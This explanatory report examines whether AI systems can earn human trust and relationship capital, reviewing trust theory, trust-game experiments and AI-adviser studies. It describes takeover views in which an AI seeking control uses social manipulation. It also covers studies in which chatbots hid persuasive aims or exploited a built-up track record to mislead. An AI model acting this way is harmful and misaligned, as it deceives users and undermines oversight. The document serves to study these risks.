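# Whether AI Systems Can Build Interpersonal Trust and Relationship Capital

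## What trust and relationship capital are, and how to test whether an AI has them

Trust between people is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because one expects that person to be capable and well-intentioned. A patient trusts a surgeon in this way, and a junior employee trusts her manager when she tells him about a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Trust also gives people influence. People with a long record of fair dealing and many acquaintances who owe them something can often get a loan, a vote or an introduction that a cleverer stranger could not. Relationship capital is the help, information, introductions and loyalty that an actor can draw on through its relationships.

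AI systems now hold conversations, give advice and carry out work, so they too might earn trust and build relationship capital. How far they can do so matters, because a trusted AI system could get people to do things for it, and people who trust the wrong system could end up worse off. Everyday speech is a poor guide to what counts as trust, because people say they trust a bridge, a bank and a spouse, and not all of those cases involve trust in the sense above.

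### What people judge when they decide to trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a work of management theory, defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to one identifiable party whom she sees as acting by choice, whether or not she can watch or control that party. This definition excludes several things that look like trust. If a powerful manager would punish a colleague for cheating her, an employee may cooperate with him even though she distrusts him, because she runs little risk and so needs little trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, which is why his staff keep bad news from him. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on rain, but there is no other party for him to trust.

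Earlier writers had listed as many as ten qualities that make someone trustworthy, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor in particular, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A senior colleague may know the company thoroughly and be known for keeping his word, yet feel no attachment to the employee. If she tells him about her shortcomings, he may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A mentor who is fond of her but clueless is no safer, because he may unintentionally damage her career by telling the wrong person.

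Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more later, as they see evidence of it in their direct dealings. They added that strong organisational controls can hinder trust, because good conduct under close supervision may look like a response to the supervision. These were propositions for others to test, but the point about controls applies readily to AI. A user who knows that a company trains and monitors its chatbot may credit the company, rather than the chatbot, for the chatbot's good behaviour.

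The same model distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from acting on it. The trustor takes on risk only when she acts, and in the model she acts only if her trust exceeds the risk she sees in the situation. A questionnaire can therefore record trust that would never lead anyone to act.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Someone who trusts depends on another person's good will, and so can be betrayed. Reliance is depending on someone or something to work as expected, without assuming good will. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers who no longer trust each other may keep buying from the local shop because they rely on other shoppers' fear of the new security guards. Similarly, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept, they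 might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

Baier also treated trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has overstepped that discretion, even if she meant well. Any assessment of whether people trust an AI system therefore needs to specify what they are trusting it with, since a user may give a chatbot her tax return but refuse to let it write to her sister.

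On the definitions above, a person can trust an AI even if it has no good will, because those definitions depend largely on what the trustor expects. Someone who believes that a chatbot wishes her well, confides in it for that reason, and feels betrayed when it fails her has trusted it. Her trust may be unwarranted, but that is a separate question, and often a more urgent one. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, summarise a common view that trust in humans involves beliefs about benevolence, integrity and intentions, whereas trust in AI chiefly concerns ability and reliability because AI systems lack intentions. In Baier's terms, that would be reliance rather than trust. Yan and colleagues themselves consider the assumption that AI cannot reciprocate in a socially meaningful way increasingly outdated.

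### Trust from evidence and trust from feeling

Psychologists and management researchers also distinguish cognitive trust, which is based on evidence of competence and dependability, from affective trust, which is based on the feeling that the other person cares. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, tried to measure the two separately. He surveyed 194 managers and professionals, recruited through an executive business programme in southern California, and assembled 175 pairs of colleagues. Each manager rated statements about a colleague on a seven-point scale. Some statements concerned the colleague's professionalism and track record, while others were more personal, such as that both would feel a loss if one of them moved away.

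Cognitive trust strongly predicted affective trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63 (zero would mean no link). Affective trust was also higher when the pair interacted often and when the colleague reported taking a personal interest in the manager. Managers who felt affective trust were much more likely to say that they listened to the colleague's worries, passed on useful information and helped even when this set back their own work somewhat. This is relationship capital from the perspective of the person giving the help, though the same managers reported both the trust and the help, which probably inflates the connection.

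None of the predicted sources of cognitive trust, which were reliable performance, shared ethnic background and higher credentials, made a detectable difference. The reliability result is only weak evidence against the idea that trust follows a record, because colleagues rated their own reliability and most put themselves near the top of the scale, at 6.2 out of 7 on average. The questionnaire may also have a more basic problem. Psych Safety's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, a web guide to McAllister's paper, cites a 2023 critical review in which Legood and colleagues advise researchers against using his definitions and scales for affective trust, because they do not separate the affective and cognitive grounds well enough.

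The distinction still seems worth keeping, since the two kinds of trust appear to affect different decisions. In *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, confidence in someone's competence could mostly substitute for warmth when people decided whether to depend on them, but not when they decided whether to disclose things to them. People might therefore give an AI system plenty of work based on its competence alone, yet rarely confide in it.

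### When trust pays

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981–82, treated the decision to trust as a bet. The trustor hands over something the other party can use. If that party honours the trust, she ends up better off by a gain G than if she had kept out of it. If he betrays it, she ends up worse off by a loss L. Write P for the probability that he honours it. On average the bet pays when

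P × G > (1 − P) × L

which Coleman wrote as P/(1 − P) > L/G. Collecting the terms in P gives an equivalent and handier form:

P > L/(G + L)

Suppose a trustor stands to gain 20 if the trustee proves trustworthy and lose 80 if not. The threshold probability of trustworthiness is 80/(20 + 80), or 0.8. At a probability of 0.9, she can expect 18 in gains against 8 in losses, and should go ahead. At 0.7, she can expect 14 against 24, and should decline. If the stakes were swapped, so she could gain 80 or lose 20, a probability just above 0.2 would be enough. This is why people will take a restaurant tip from anybody but want to know a good deal about the person who manages their savings.

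The formula assumes a trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, and it doesn't specify how she estimates P. Coleman thought P was often the least well known of the three quantities, which makes information about the trustee valuable. Such information includes a track record, the observed history of an actor's conduct that others use to predict what it will do.

### One round of the trust game

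Economists study the same decision with real money in the trust game. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced it as the "investment game". Two anonymous players start with $10 each, and the first may send any part of hers to the second. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second player then decides how much to give back.

If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15 and holds $25. If he then returns $7, she finishes with $12 and he with $18, both more than the $10 they began with. If he returns nothing, she has $5 and he has $25. Her possible gain is $2 and her possible loss is $5, so by Coleman's condition, sending the $5 makes sense only if the probability that he will return the $7 is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A purely selfish second player would keep everything. A first player who expected that would send nothing,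 and the pair would forgo the extra money.

Real players mostly ignored this logic. EconPort's handbook page *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of 32 first players sent something, and the average amount was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first players lost about fifty cents by trusting. Berg and colleagues then ran the game with new players who saw a summary of how the earlier group had behaved. These first players sent only slightly more but came out about $1.10 ahead, because the second players gave more back. The statistical evidence for that improvement was fairly weak.

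*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications of the game with more than 23,000 participants. Yan and colleagues cite it for the finding that players returned an average of 37.2% of the money they received. Because the money sent is tripled, senders got back about $1.12 for every dollar, slightly better than breaking even. *Trust games* also found that people send less when they play against a simulated counterpart, an early hint that the kind of partner matters.

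People trust even when it barely pays. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) argues that if they saw trust purely as an investment, they would have to keep making bad investments, and it points to internalised norms and the pleasure of being kind as further motives. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) also cites research indicating that trust differs from ordinary risk-taking. Coleman's condition is therefore best read as a standard for when trust is a good bet. People will sometimes trust below the threshold and sometimes refuse well above it, and there is no reason to expect them to follow it more closely with an AI.

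### Relationship capital

The trust game removes nearly everything people usually base trust on: names, reputations, common friends and the prospect of meeting again. Coleman's lecture describes a case with all of them. One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The Hambros manager telexed a bank in Amsterdam, which confirmed within three minutes that the yard had its money. Nobody signed anything; the manager relied on what he knew of the shipowner's honesty and finances, and the Amsterdam bank relied on what it knew of Hambros.

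Coleman's arithmetic shows how much the manager had to rely on that knowledge. He risked losing £200,000 to gain future business whose value he could not calculate exactly. If he had valued it at £10,000, he would have needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment. A stranger with an equally good ship and argument would hardly have made him that sure by telephone in half an hour.

Relationship capital can also pass through a third person. In another of Coleman's examples, a man who had just bought a farm broke his hay baler when rain was coming. A neighbour fetched another farmer, who baled the whole field and asked only for the cost of his petrol. This farmer had never met the newcomer, but he trusted the neighbour's judgement and could expect help in return some day. Coleman called a go-between like the neighbour an advisor, who risks only the credibility of his advice. Hambros was a guarantor,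 and would have had to repay Amsterdam from its own funds if the shipowner had defaulted.

Some people build careers as intermediaries. Sam Rayburn, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and Lyndon Johnson, Majority Leader in the Senate, had reputations for keeping political promises and held posts through which much communication passed. They could collect votes from many members for a bill that only a few cared about. Those few, or the president's administration, then owed them something, and a skilful broker was owed more than he owed others. Coleman wrote that this role requires extensive information about the people one vouches for and a very high standing with the people one vouches to. An AI system might easily meet the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on other people.

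### Two positions on AI and power

An AI that wants influence, or whose makers want it to have influence, may need trust and relationships to get it. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that individual intelligence explains little of human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the difference comes from the society around them, and what a person can get from that society depends on role, rights and relationships, including whether others employ her, listen to her or pay her. An AI system would also need people to grant it these things, and they might refuse. Grace adds that AI systems have a particular handicap as employees because people do not understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. Even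 a well-behaved system is less attractive to use if nobody can verify that it behaves well. She allows that AI systems are probably better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating, and that a large enough advantage in competence could outweigh the distrust.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a different view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter, he counted social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control, and thought that a system good at AI research might build social skills it lacked at the start. On this view, a capable system can acquire trusted relationships as it acquires other things. It might also do without them, for instance by running its own companies and dealing mainly with other AI systems. This view rests on Bostrom's claim that humans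 owe their dominance to slightly better cognitive functions than other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised that claim in a review that *Superintelligence 8* mentions. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether social skill can replace a history of dealings. A persuasive speaker may get a single favour from a stranger, but the Hambros manager lent on knowledge built up over years, and it is far from obvious that skill alone could replace that knowledge in one conversation. The question is partly empirical, and evidence on how people treat AI systems can narrow the disagreement.

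### Eight tests

The tests below range from having a first conversation with an AI to acting on what it says. An AI is labelled if its conversation partner knows from the start that it is an AI, and undisclosed if no one has told the partner this.

1. A first hearing. People give a labelled AI some trust before it has any record with them. It fails if they discount advice that they would have accepted from a human stranger.
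2. A record. Trust rises as the AI behaves well over repeated dealings and falls when it behaves badly. Trust that stays the same whatever the AI does is a bad sign, and so is trust that one small error wipes out for good.
3. Closeness. Over weeks, people come to feel that the AI cares about them or shares something with them, and they confide in it as well as giving it tasks.
4. Presence. Social presence is the sense of being with another person, strongest face to face and weaker over voice or text. An AI that cannot walk into a room has to win trust through voice, video or writing that people would otherwise have kept for someone they had met.
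5. A stake. A stake is something an actor stands to lose if it betrays trust. People often look for a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy actor would find too expensive, and it is disputed whether trust in a party with nothing to lose is really trust.
6. Number of relationships. One person can keep up only so many. Copies of a single AI model can hold parallel relationships with a great many people at once, and the test is whether each of those people still gets, and gives, what a relationship normally involves.
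7. Survival of discovery. Discovery is the moment a person learns that a partner she took for human was an AI. If her trust collapses at that point, she had placed it in a human who did not exist, and the AI can no longer draw on it.
8. Action at a cost. People put money, time, reputation or safety behind the AI's word when they could lose by it. Mayer and colleagues insisted that researchers measure this step by what people actually do, so a high score on a questionnaire does not pass.

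## Whether people trust an AI they have just met

In the 1990s, the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people apply social rules to computers. They argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that once a machine has an interactive feature such as speech, people automatically treat it politely and stereotype it, much as they do other people. If people also apply these rules to trust, they should trust an AI labelled as such about as much as a human stranger. A rival view is that people have separate expectations for machines, so they may trust a machine more or less than a person depending on the task. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) reviews the evidence for both views and finds it mixed.

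### What people go on when there is no record

People judge a stranger by what he seems to want and how capable he seems of getting it. Psychologists call these warmth and competence, and they correspond roughly to benevolence and ability. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested how much each matters when the stranger is an AI. They had 400 US adults play one round of the trust game with ten tokens. Participants first read a short description of the other player, who was presented as a human or an AI agent, with a skill rating of 1/10 or 10/10 at the game, and as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself.

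On average, participants sent 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI agents. The whole gap came from the self-interested players, who received 4.85 tokens if human and 3.47 if AI. When participants read that the player wanted what was best for them, they sent 6.31 tokens to a human and 6.32 to an AI. The player's skill made a smaller difference, which was about the same for humans and AI agents. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had instead predicted that competence would matter most for an AI.

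This counts against the common view that trust in AI depends mainly on ability. But it comes from one experiment with tokens worth a penny each, and the evidence that warmth matters more for AI was only just statistically significant. The experimenters also told participants what the other player wanted, whereas outside the laboratory any chatbot can claim to act in its user's interests.

### Closeness after fifteen minutes

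In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) replaced the one-line description with a conversation. Their 492 participants, students in Germany aged 18 to 35, spent 15 minutes on a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering the same questions and gradually reveal more about themselves. Some participants answered eight small-talk questions, while others answered eight personal ones about topics such as their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship.

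Participants had no live partner; the researchers had collected all the replies beforehand. Six people wrote half of the replies in a laboratory, believing they were writing to a partner in the same room. PaLM 2, a Google language model, generated the other half in February 2024. From a one-sentence prompt, it generated six fictional 25-year-old students and replies for each. A fake waiting room and random delays of a few seconds made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with the overlap increasing from picture to picture.

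| Questions | What participants believed | Closeness, human-written replies | Closeness, AI-written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Partner is human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal | Partner is human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Personal | Partner is an AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the averages that Kleinert and colleagues published for each label and each source. Among people who believed their partner was human, AI-written replies produced more closeness than human-written ones on personal questions. Human-written replies produced more closeness on small talk, but that difference could be due to chance.

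Self-disclosure seems to explain part of the AI's lead. A word-counting program scored each set of replies for words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI-written replies averaged 38.0, compared with 32.3 for the human ones. Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores, although the scores accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. Participants also disclosed slightly more themselves when the replies came from the AI. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back on emotional subjects because a listener may react coldly or misuse what they say, and that this concern does not apply to a language model. However, the study used only twelve sets of replies, so some other difference in the writing could be responsible.

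Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of reply. Closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation for these participants. They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, though what they wrote was no less personal. The researchers interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation.

The paper's full title includes the claim that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which slightly overstates the results. The AI label did not hurt AI-written replies significantly more than human-written ones. It is safer to conclude that the label reduces closeness with any partner, and that nobody yet knows whether an AI labelled as AI still outperforms humans.

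Other limits could bias the results in either direction. The replies were scripted and stayed the same whatever the participant wrote, and PaLM 2 is several generations old, so a current model in live conversation might do much better. Students may be more at ease with chatbots than other people are. Participants in the AI-labelled condition were reading about the treasured memories of a 25-year-old who they knew did not exist. They might respond differently to a chatbot speaking as itself.

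Closeness also differs from trust. The researchers had participants play a trust game for real money after the conversation, but they dropped the measure because 47.4% of participants sent the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

### Games with a partner known to be an AI

Economic games put money at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either a human or a learning algorithm that could not chat. They misled about half of each group about whether their partner was a human or an algorithm.

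Combining partners labeled as bots and partners labeled as humans, people cooperated with the algorithm in 46% of rounds and with humans in 41%. But believing that the partner was a bot cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. The label made no detectable difference in the first round but reduced cooperation in the second and third, whether or not the partner had cooperated. So people seem to have been as willing to cooperate with a supposed bot at first, but then gave it less credit for how it played. Telling another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human had almost no effect.

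Later experiments used language models. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented the same model to 30 participants as a human, a rule-based program and a language model, and found that the description affected most measures of cooperation. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games. In some cases ChatGPT made the decision for the other player, a real person who kept the winnings, so participants who treated ChatGPT badly were taking money from that person.

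| Decision | When the other person decides | When ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: people who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: people who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: people who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: people who made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

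In the stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates too, so cooperating depends more on confidence in the other player than on generosity. In the coordination game, two players earn a reward if they name the same planet. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses.

The differences are modest but all in the same direction. People who had used ChatGPT before did not react better to it, and neither did those who knew it had instructions to follow the other person's stated preferences. When participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards a person. An undisclosed AI can therefore receive the trust people give a human stranger, at least until they discover it is an AI.

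### Why people cooperate less with an AI that cooperates

ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so participants who held back were mistaken about it. They could not discover this because the experiment gave no feedback between games. On average, participants expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person. Their caution was more justified in the trust game, where the early-2023 version of ChatGPT often sent money but returned little.

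But low expectations are only part of the explanation. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) describe earlier experiments in which Americans expected an AI to cooperate about as much as a human, but still took advantage of it more often. They compared 604 of those American participants with 600 people in Japan, who played either the prisoner's dilemma or a simple trust game once. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

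The first player stands to gain 40 points or lose 30, so by Coleman's condition should hand over the decision if the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or about 43%. The second player faces no such uncertainty, so if she takes the 100 points, it is because she wants them, not because she distrusts the other player. Americans reported feeling bad about exploiting a human but not about exploiting a machine, and cooperated less with AI overall. People in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either and cooperated equally with both. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT was deciding, even though a person would bear the loss.

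Which explanation is right affects how an AI could gain influence. If people expect too little of it, good conduct might eventually correct that expectation. If they expect it to behave well and feel free to take advantage, good conduct alone won't help, and the AI will have trouble building relationship capital because people won't feel they owe it anything.

An AI that is less accommodating may do better. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 participants play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, briefly exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. The researchers told participants whether they were playing with humans or machines, and gave each language-model agent one of three characters. Cooperative agents always cooperated, selfish agents mostly defected, and fair agents usually cooperated but gave slightly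 more weight to their own interests and sometimes broke a promise.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other humans. They cooperated less with the selfish agents and, more surprisingly, less with the cooperative ones. Participants also earned a bonus for accurately guessing how often others in their group cooperated, and those playing with fair agents gave the highest estimates. Those playing with cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the kindness or exploit it. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that fair agents had established cooperation as the norm. The fair agents differed from the others in several ways, so their broken promises may not have helped, but the experiment shows that labelling an agent as an AI does not always reduce cooperation.

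### Learning what the AI is for

In most of these experiments, a label told people something they could not otherwise have known, but chatbot users often already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) separated the effect of learning that a partner is an AI from the effect of learning what it is trying to do. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and hide this aim. A third saw no notice, a third saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and the rest saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its goal.

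Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people given no notice, 13.1 among those shown the AI label and only 6.3 among those who had read the chatbot's instructions. The label alone made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People who knew its purpose rated it about five points colder out of 100, found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more in their minds and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

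In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The label therefore told them almost nothing new, so these results don't show that people trust an AI as much as a human. The result for intent is more informative, and it fits Samson and Zaleskiewicz's finding that people trust an AI less when they think it serves someone else's interests. But the notice combined the goal, the method and the concealment, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which of them put people off. Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points in the direction it was pushing.

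### Strangers, friends and partners

Zhang and colleagues asked 289 adults in China and 288 in the United States to rate the trustworthiness of various people and two kinds of AI: software such as chatbots, and AI with a physical body. In both countries, participants rated AI below family and close friends but well above strangers. Chinese participants also rated AI above ordinary friends and distant relatives. Americans rated software about level with those two groups and AI with a physical body slightly above them.

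These ratings seem to conflict with the games, where people trusted a human stranger at least as much as an AI and usually more, probably because the ratings measure something else. Participants answered only one question about each kind of AI, and the examples of AI with a body included smart speakers, drones and robot vacuum cleaners. Someone who calls a vacuum cleaner trustworthy most likely means that they can rely on it to work. The question was also very general. A person can reasonably expect better information from a chatbot than from a stranger and still prefer to have the stranger hold their money.

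In *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, Dolan (2026) reports four experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky in which people in romantic relationships imagined investing money. In the first, 301 participants chose between a riskier and a safer fund for a $10,000 inheritance, then received advice to switch. They were considerably more willing to follow the advice if it came from their partner than from an AI adviser. Affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cared about them, predicted their answers much better than cognitive trust did.

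In the second experiment, the researchers called the AI "Alex", and participants became as willing to follow its advice as their partner's. Advice was probably easy to accept because the inheritance was imaginary, and people would probably want more than a name before moving their own savings. In two further experiments, participants welcomed advice from a partner who had used AI as much as advice from the partner alone. People may therefore listen to an AI's advice when it comes through someone they already trust, much as the newcomer in Coleman's example got his hay baled through a neighbour.

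### What to measure at first contact

A questionnaire alone could badly mislead an assessor. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, yet they broke their promises to the agents more often than to humans. An assessor who looked only at the ratings would have missed that people were less willing to cooperate with the cooperative agents than with each other.

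It is better to collect evidence of what people say about their trust and how they act on it from the same people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answer three questions about how far they trust an AI, then receive 100 points, convertible into money, and decide how many to send it in a one-round trust game. The AI itself decides how much to return, and participants know that it is trying to maximise its own points. The amount they send therefore measures their trust when the AI has an incentive to keep the points, which a general question about trustworthiness does not measure.

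The stakes should not be too low, because half the participants may then send everything, as they did in Germany. The assessor should also ask how much people expect to get back, because some send money out of kindness rather than trust. A prisoner's dilemma is a poor substitute for the trust game, since a player may defect out of fear or greed. If people also play the second role in the trust game, the assessor can see whether they return the AI's favours, which matters for relationship capital.

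Secrets are harder to measure than money. Counting emotional words is a start, but someone can write at length about her feelings without revealing anything that could hurt her. A stricter test would be to ask for facts that she would not want an employer or relative to know, and count how many she gives. Even then, she may confide in a chatbot because she thinks no one is listening, which involves little vulnerability and so little trust. The assessor can check for this by telling some participants, truthfully, who will be able to read their answers.

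Whatever people entrust to the AI, the natural comparison is with what they entrust to a human stranger who makes the same request in the same words. The assessor should ask participants afterwards whom they thought they were dealing with, because if everyone recognises an unlabelled chatbot as an AI, the test does not measure trust in an undisclosed AI. Some participants should also be told whose interests the AI serves before they decide what to entrust. If they entrust much less than the others, the initial trust in the AI depended on people not knowing its purpose.

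## Building a track record through repeated dealings

People who deal with each other repeatedly can soon judge each other by past behavior rather than first impressions. An AI system might earn trust in the same way. How much trust a good record justifies depends on what produced it, because a dishonest actor can also behave well for a while.

### From a record to an estimate

Suppose someone knows nothing about an adviser and considers every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The adviser then gives good advice n times in a row. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts the adviser's expected reliability at

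(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Before any dealings, this estimate is 1/2. Three good outcomes raise it to 0.8 and a fourth to 0.83, but it takes 99 to exceed 0.99. Combined with Coleman's condition, the formula implies that trusting the adviser is worthwhile once n + 1 is greater than L/G, the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Four good outcomes are enough if the trustor could lose four times what she could gain. The Hambros manager, who could lose about 20 times as much as he could gain, would have needed 20. With one bad outcome in the record, the trustor needs twice as many good ones, eight to exceed 0.8 and 198 to exceed 0.99.

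The formula assumes that the adviser is equally reliable whatever is at stake, which isn't true of a strategic actor. Suppose half of all borrowers are honest and the other half repay only loans under $1,000. A lender makes 99 loans of $100 to one borrower, who repays them all. The formula gives him a reliability of 0.99. But both kinds of borrower would have repaid all 99 loans, so the chance that this one is honest is still 50%, and the lender has learned nothing about whether he would repay $10,000.

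In economics, Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that slight uncertainty about a player's motives can make it worthwhile for that player to acquire a reputation early in a repeated game. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. The person with uncertain motives becomes credible by consistently giving accurate information or doing useful services, and in some situations he then benefits from exploiting his reputation.

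### When honesty pays

Even a selfish actor may stay honest if it expects enough future business. Suppose it earns c from each honest dealing, could take t by cheating once, and would get no more business after that. Write δ for the probability that each dealing leads to another. Honest conduct then earns c/(1 − δ) on average, so honesty pays when

c/(1 − δ) ≥ t

or equivalently when δ ≥ 1 − c/t. A bookkeeper who earns $100 a job and could steal $1,000 has reason to stay honest if the chance of another job is at least 90%. If she could steal $10,000, the chance has to be at least 99%. A client who suddenly gives her access to a much larger account may therefore turn a reliable bookkeeper into a thief, although her character hasn't changed.

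The condition also assumes that victims notice the cheating, that a cheat cannot come back under another name, and that the actor cares about losing future earnings. It is far from clear that an AI cares about this.

### Four experiments with AI advisers

People often cannot tell whether advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

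The AI adviser was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. Some participants received feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the percentage who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

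| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI adviser | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI adviser | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI adviser | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI adviser | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a final question that each participant had been unsure about. The third, with 420 students, made persuasion harder by using the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, the helpful adviser, which had been right all four times before, still talked 67% of people out of a correct answer, compared with 21% for the unhelpful one, which had been wrong all four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and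 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 67% also shows how a good record can be used against the people who rely on it. After four correct answers, a participant with a uniform prior would have estimated the adviser's reliability at 0.83. The fifth answer was wrong because the researchers had instructed the adviser to change strategy, which participants could not have known from the first four.

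People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the third experiment's early conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But participants who had resisted an unhelpful adviser's false claims were no more sceptical of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

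### Why trust started high

The fourth experiment tested whether people are wary of an adviser until it has proved itself. It involved 386 American adults, some of whom served as human advisers. The AI adviser was now GPT-5, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. The AI was already more persuasive in first conversations, where it persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers.

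After four correct answers, the AI's success rose only from 83% to 90%, and the human advisers' from 50% to 51%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 83% is somewhat inflated, because advice in the first conversation was more often true than advice in the last. In a fairer comparison, the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%, so a good record may have helped a little. A mixed record had a much larger effect, reducing the AI's success to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models tends to start high and fall with experience.

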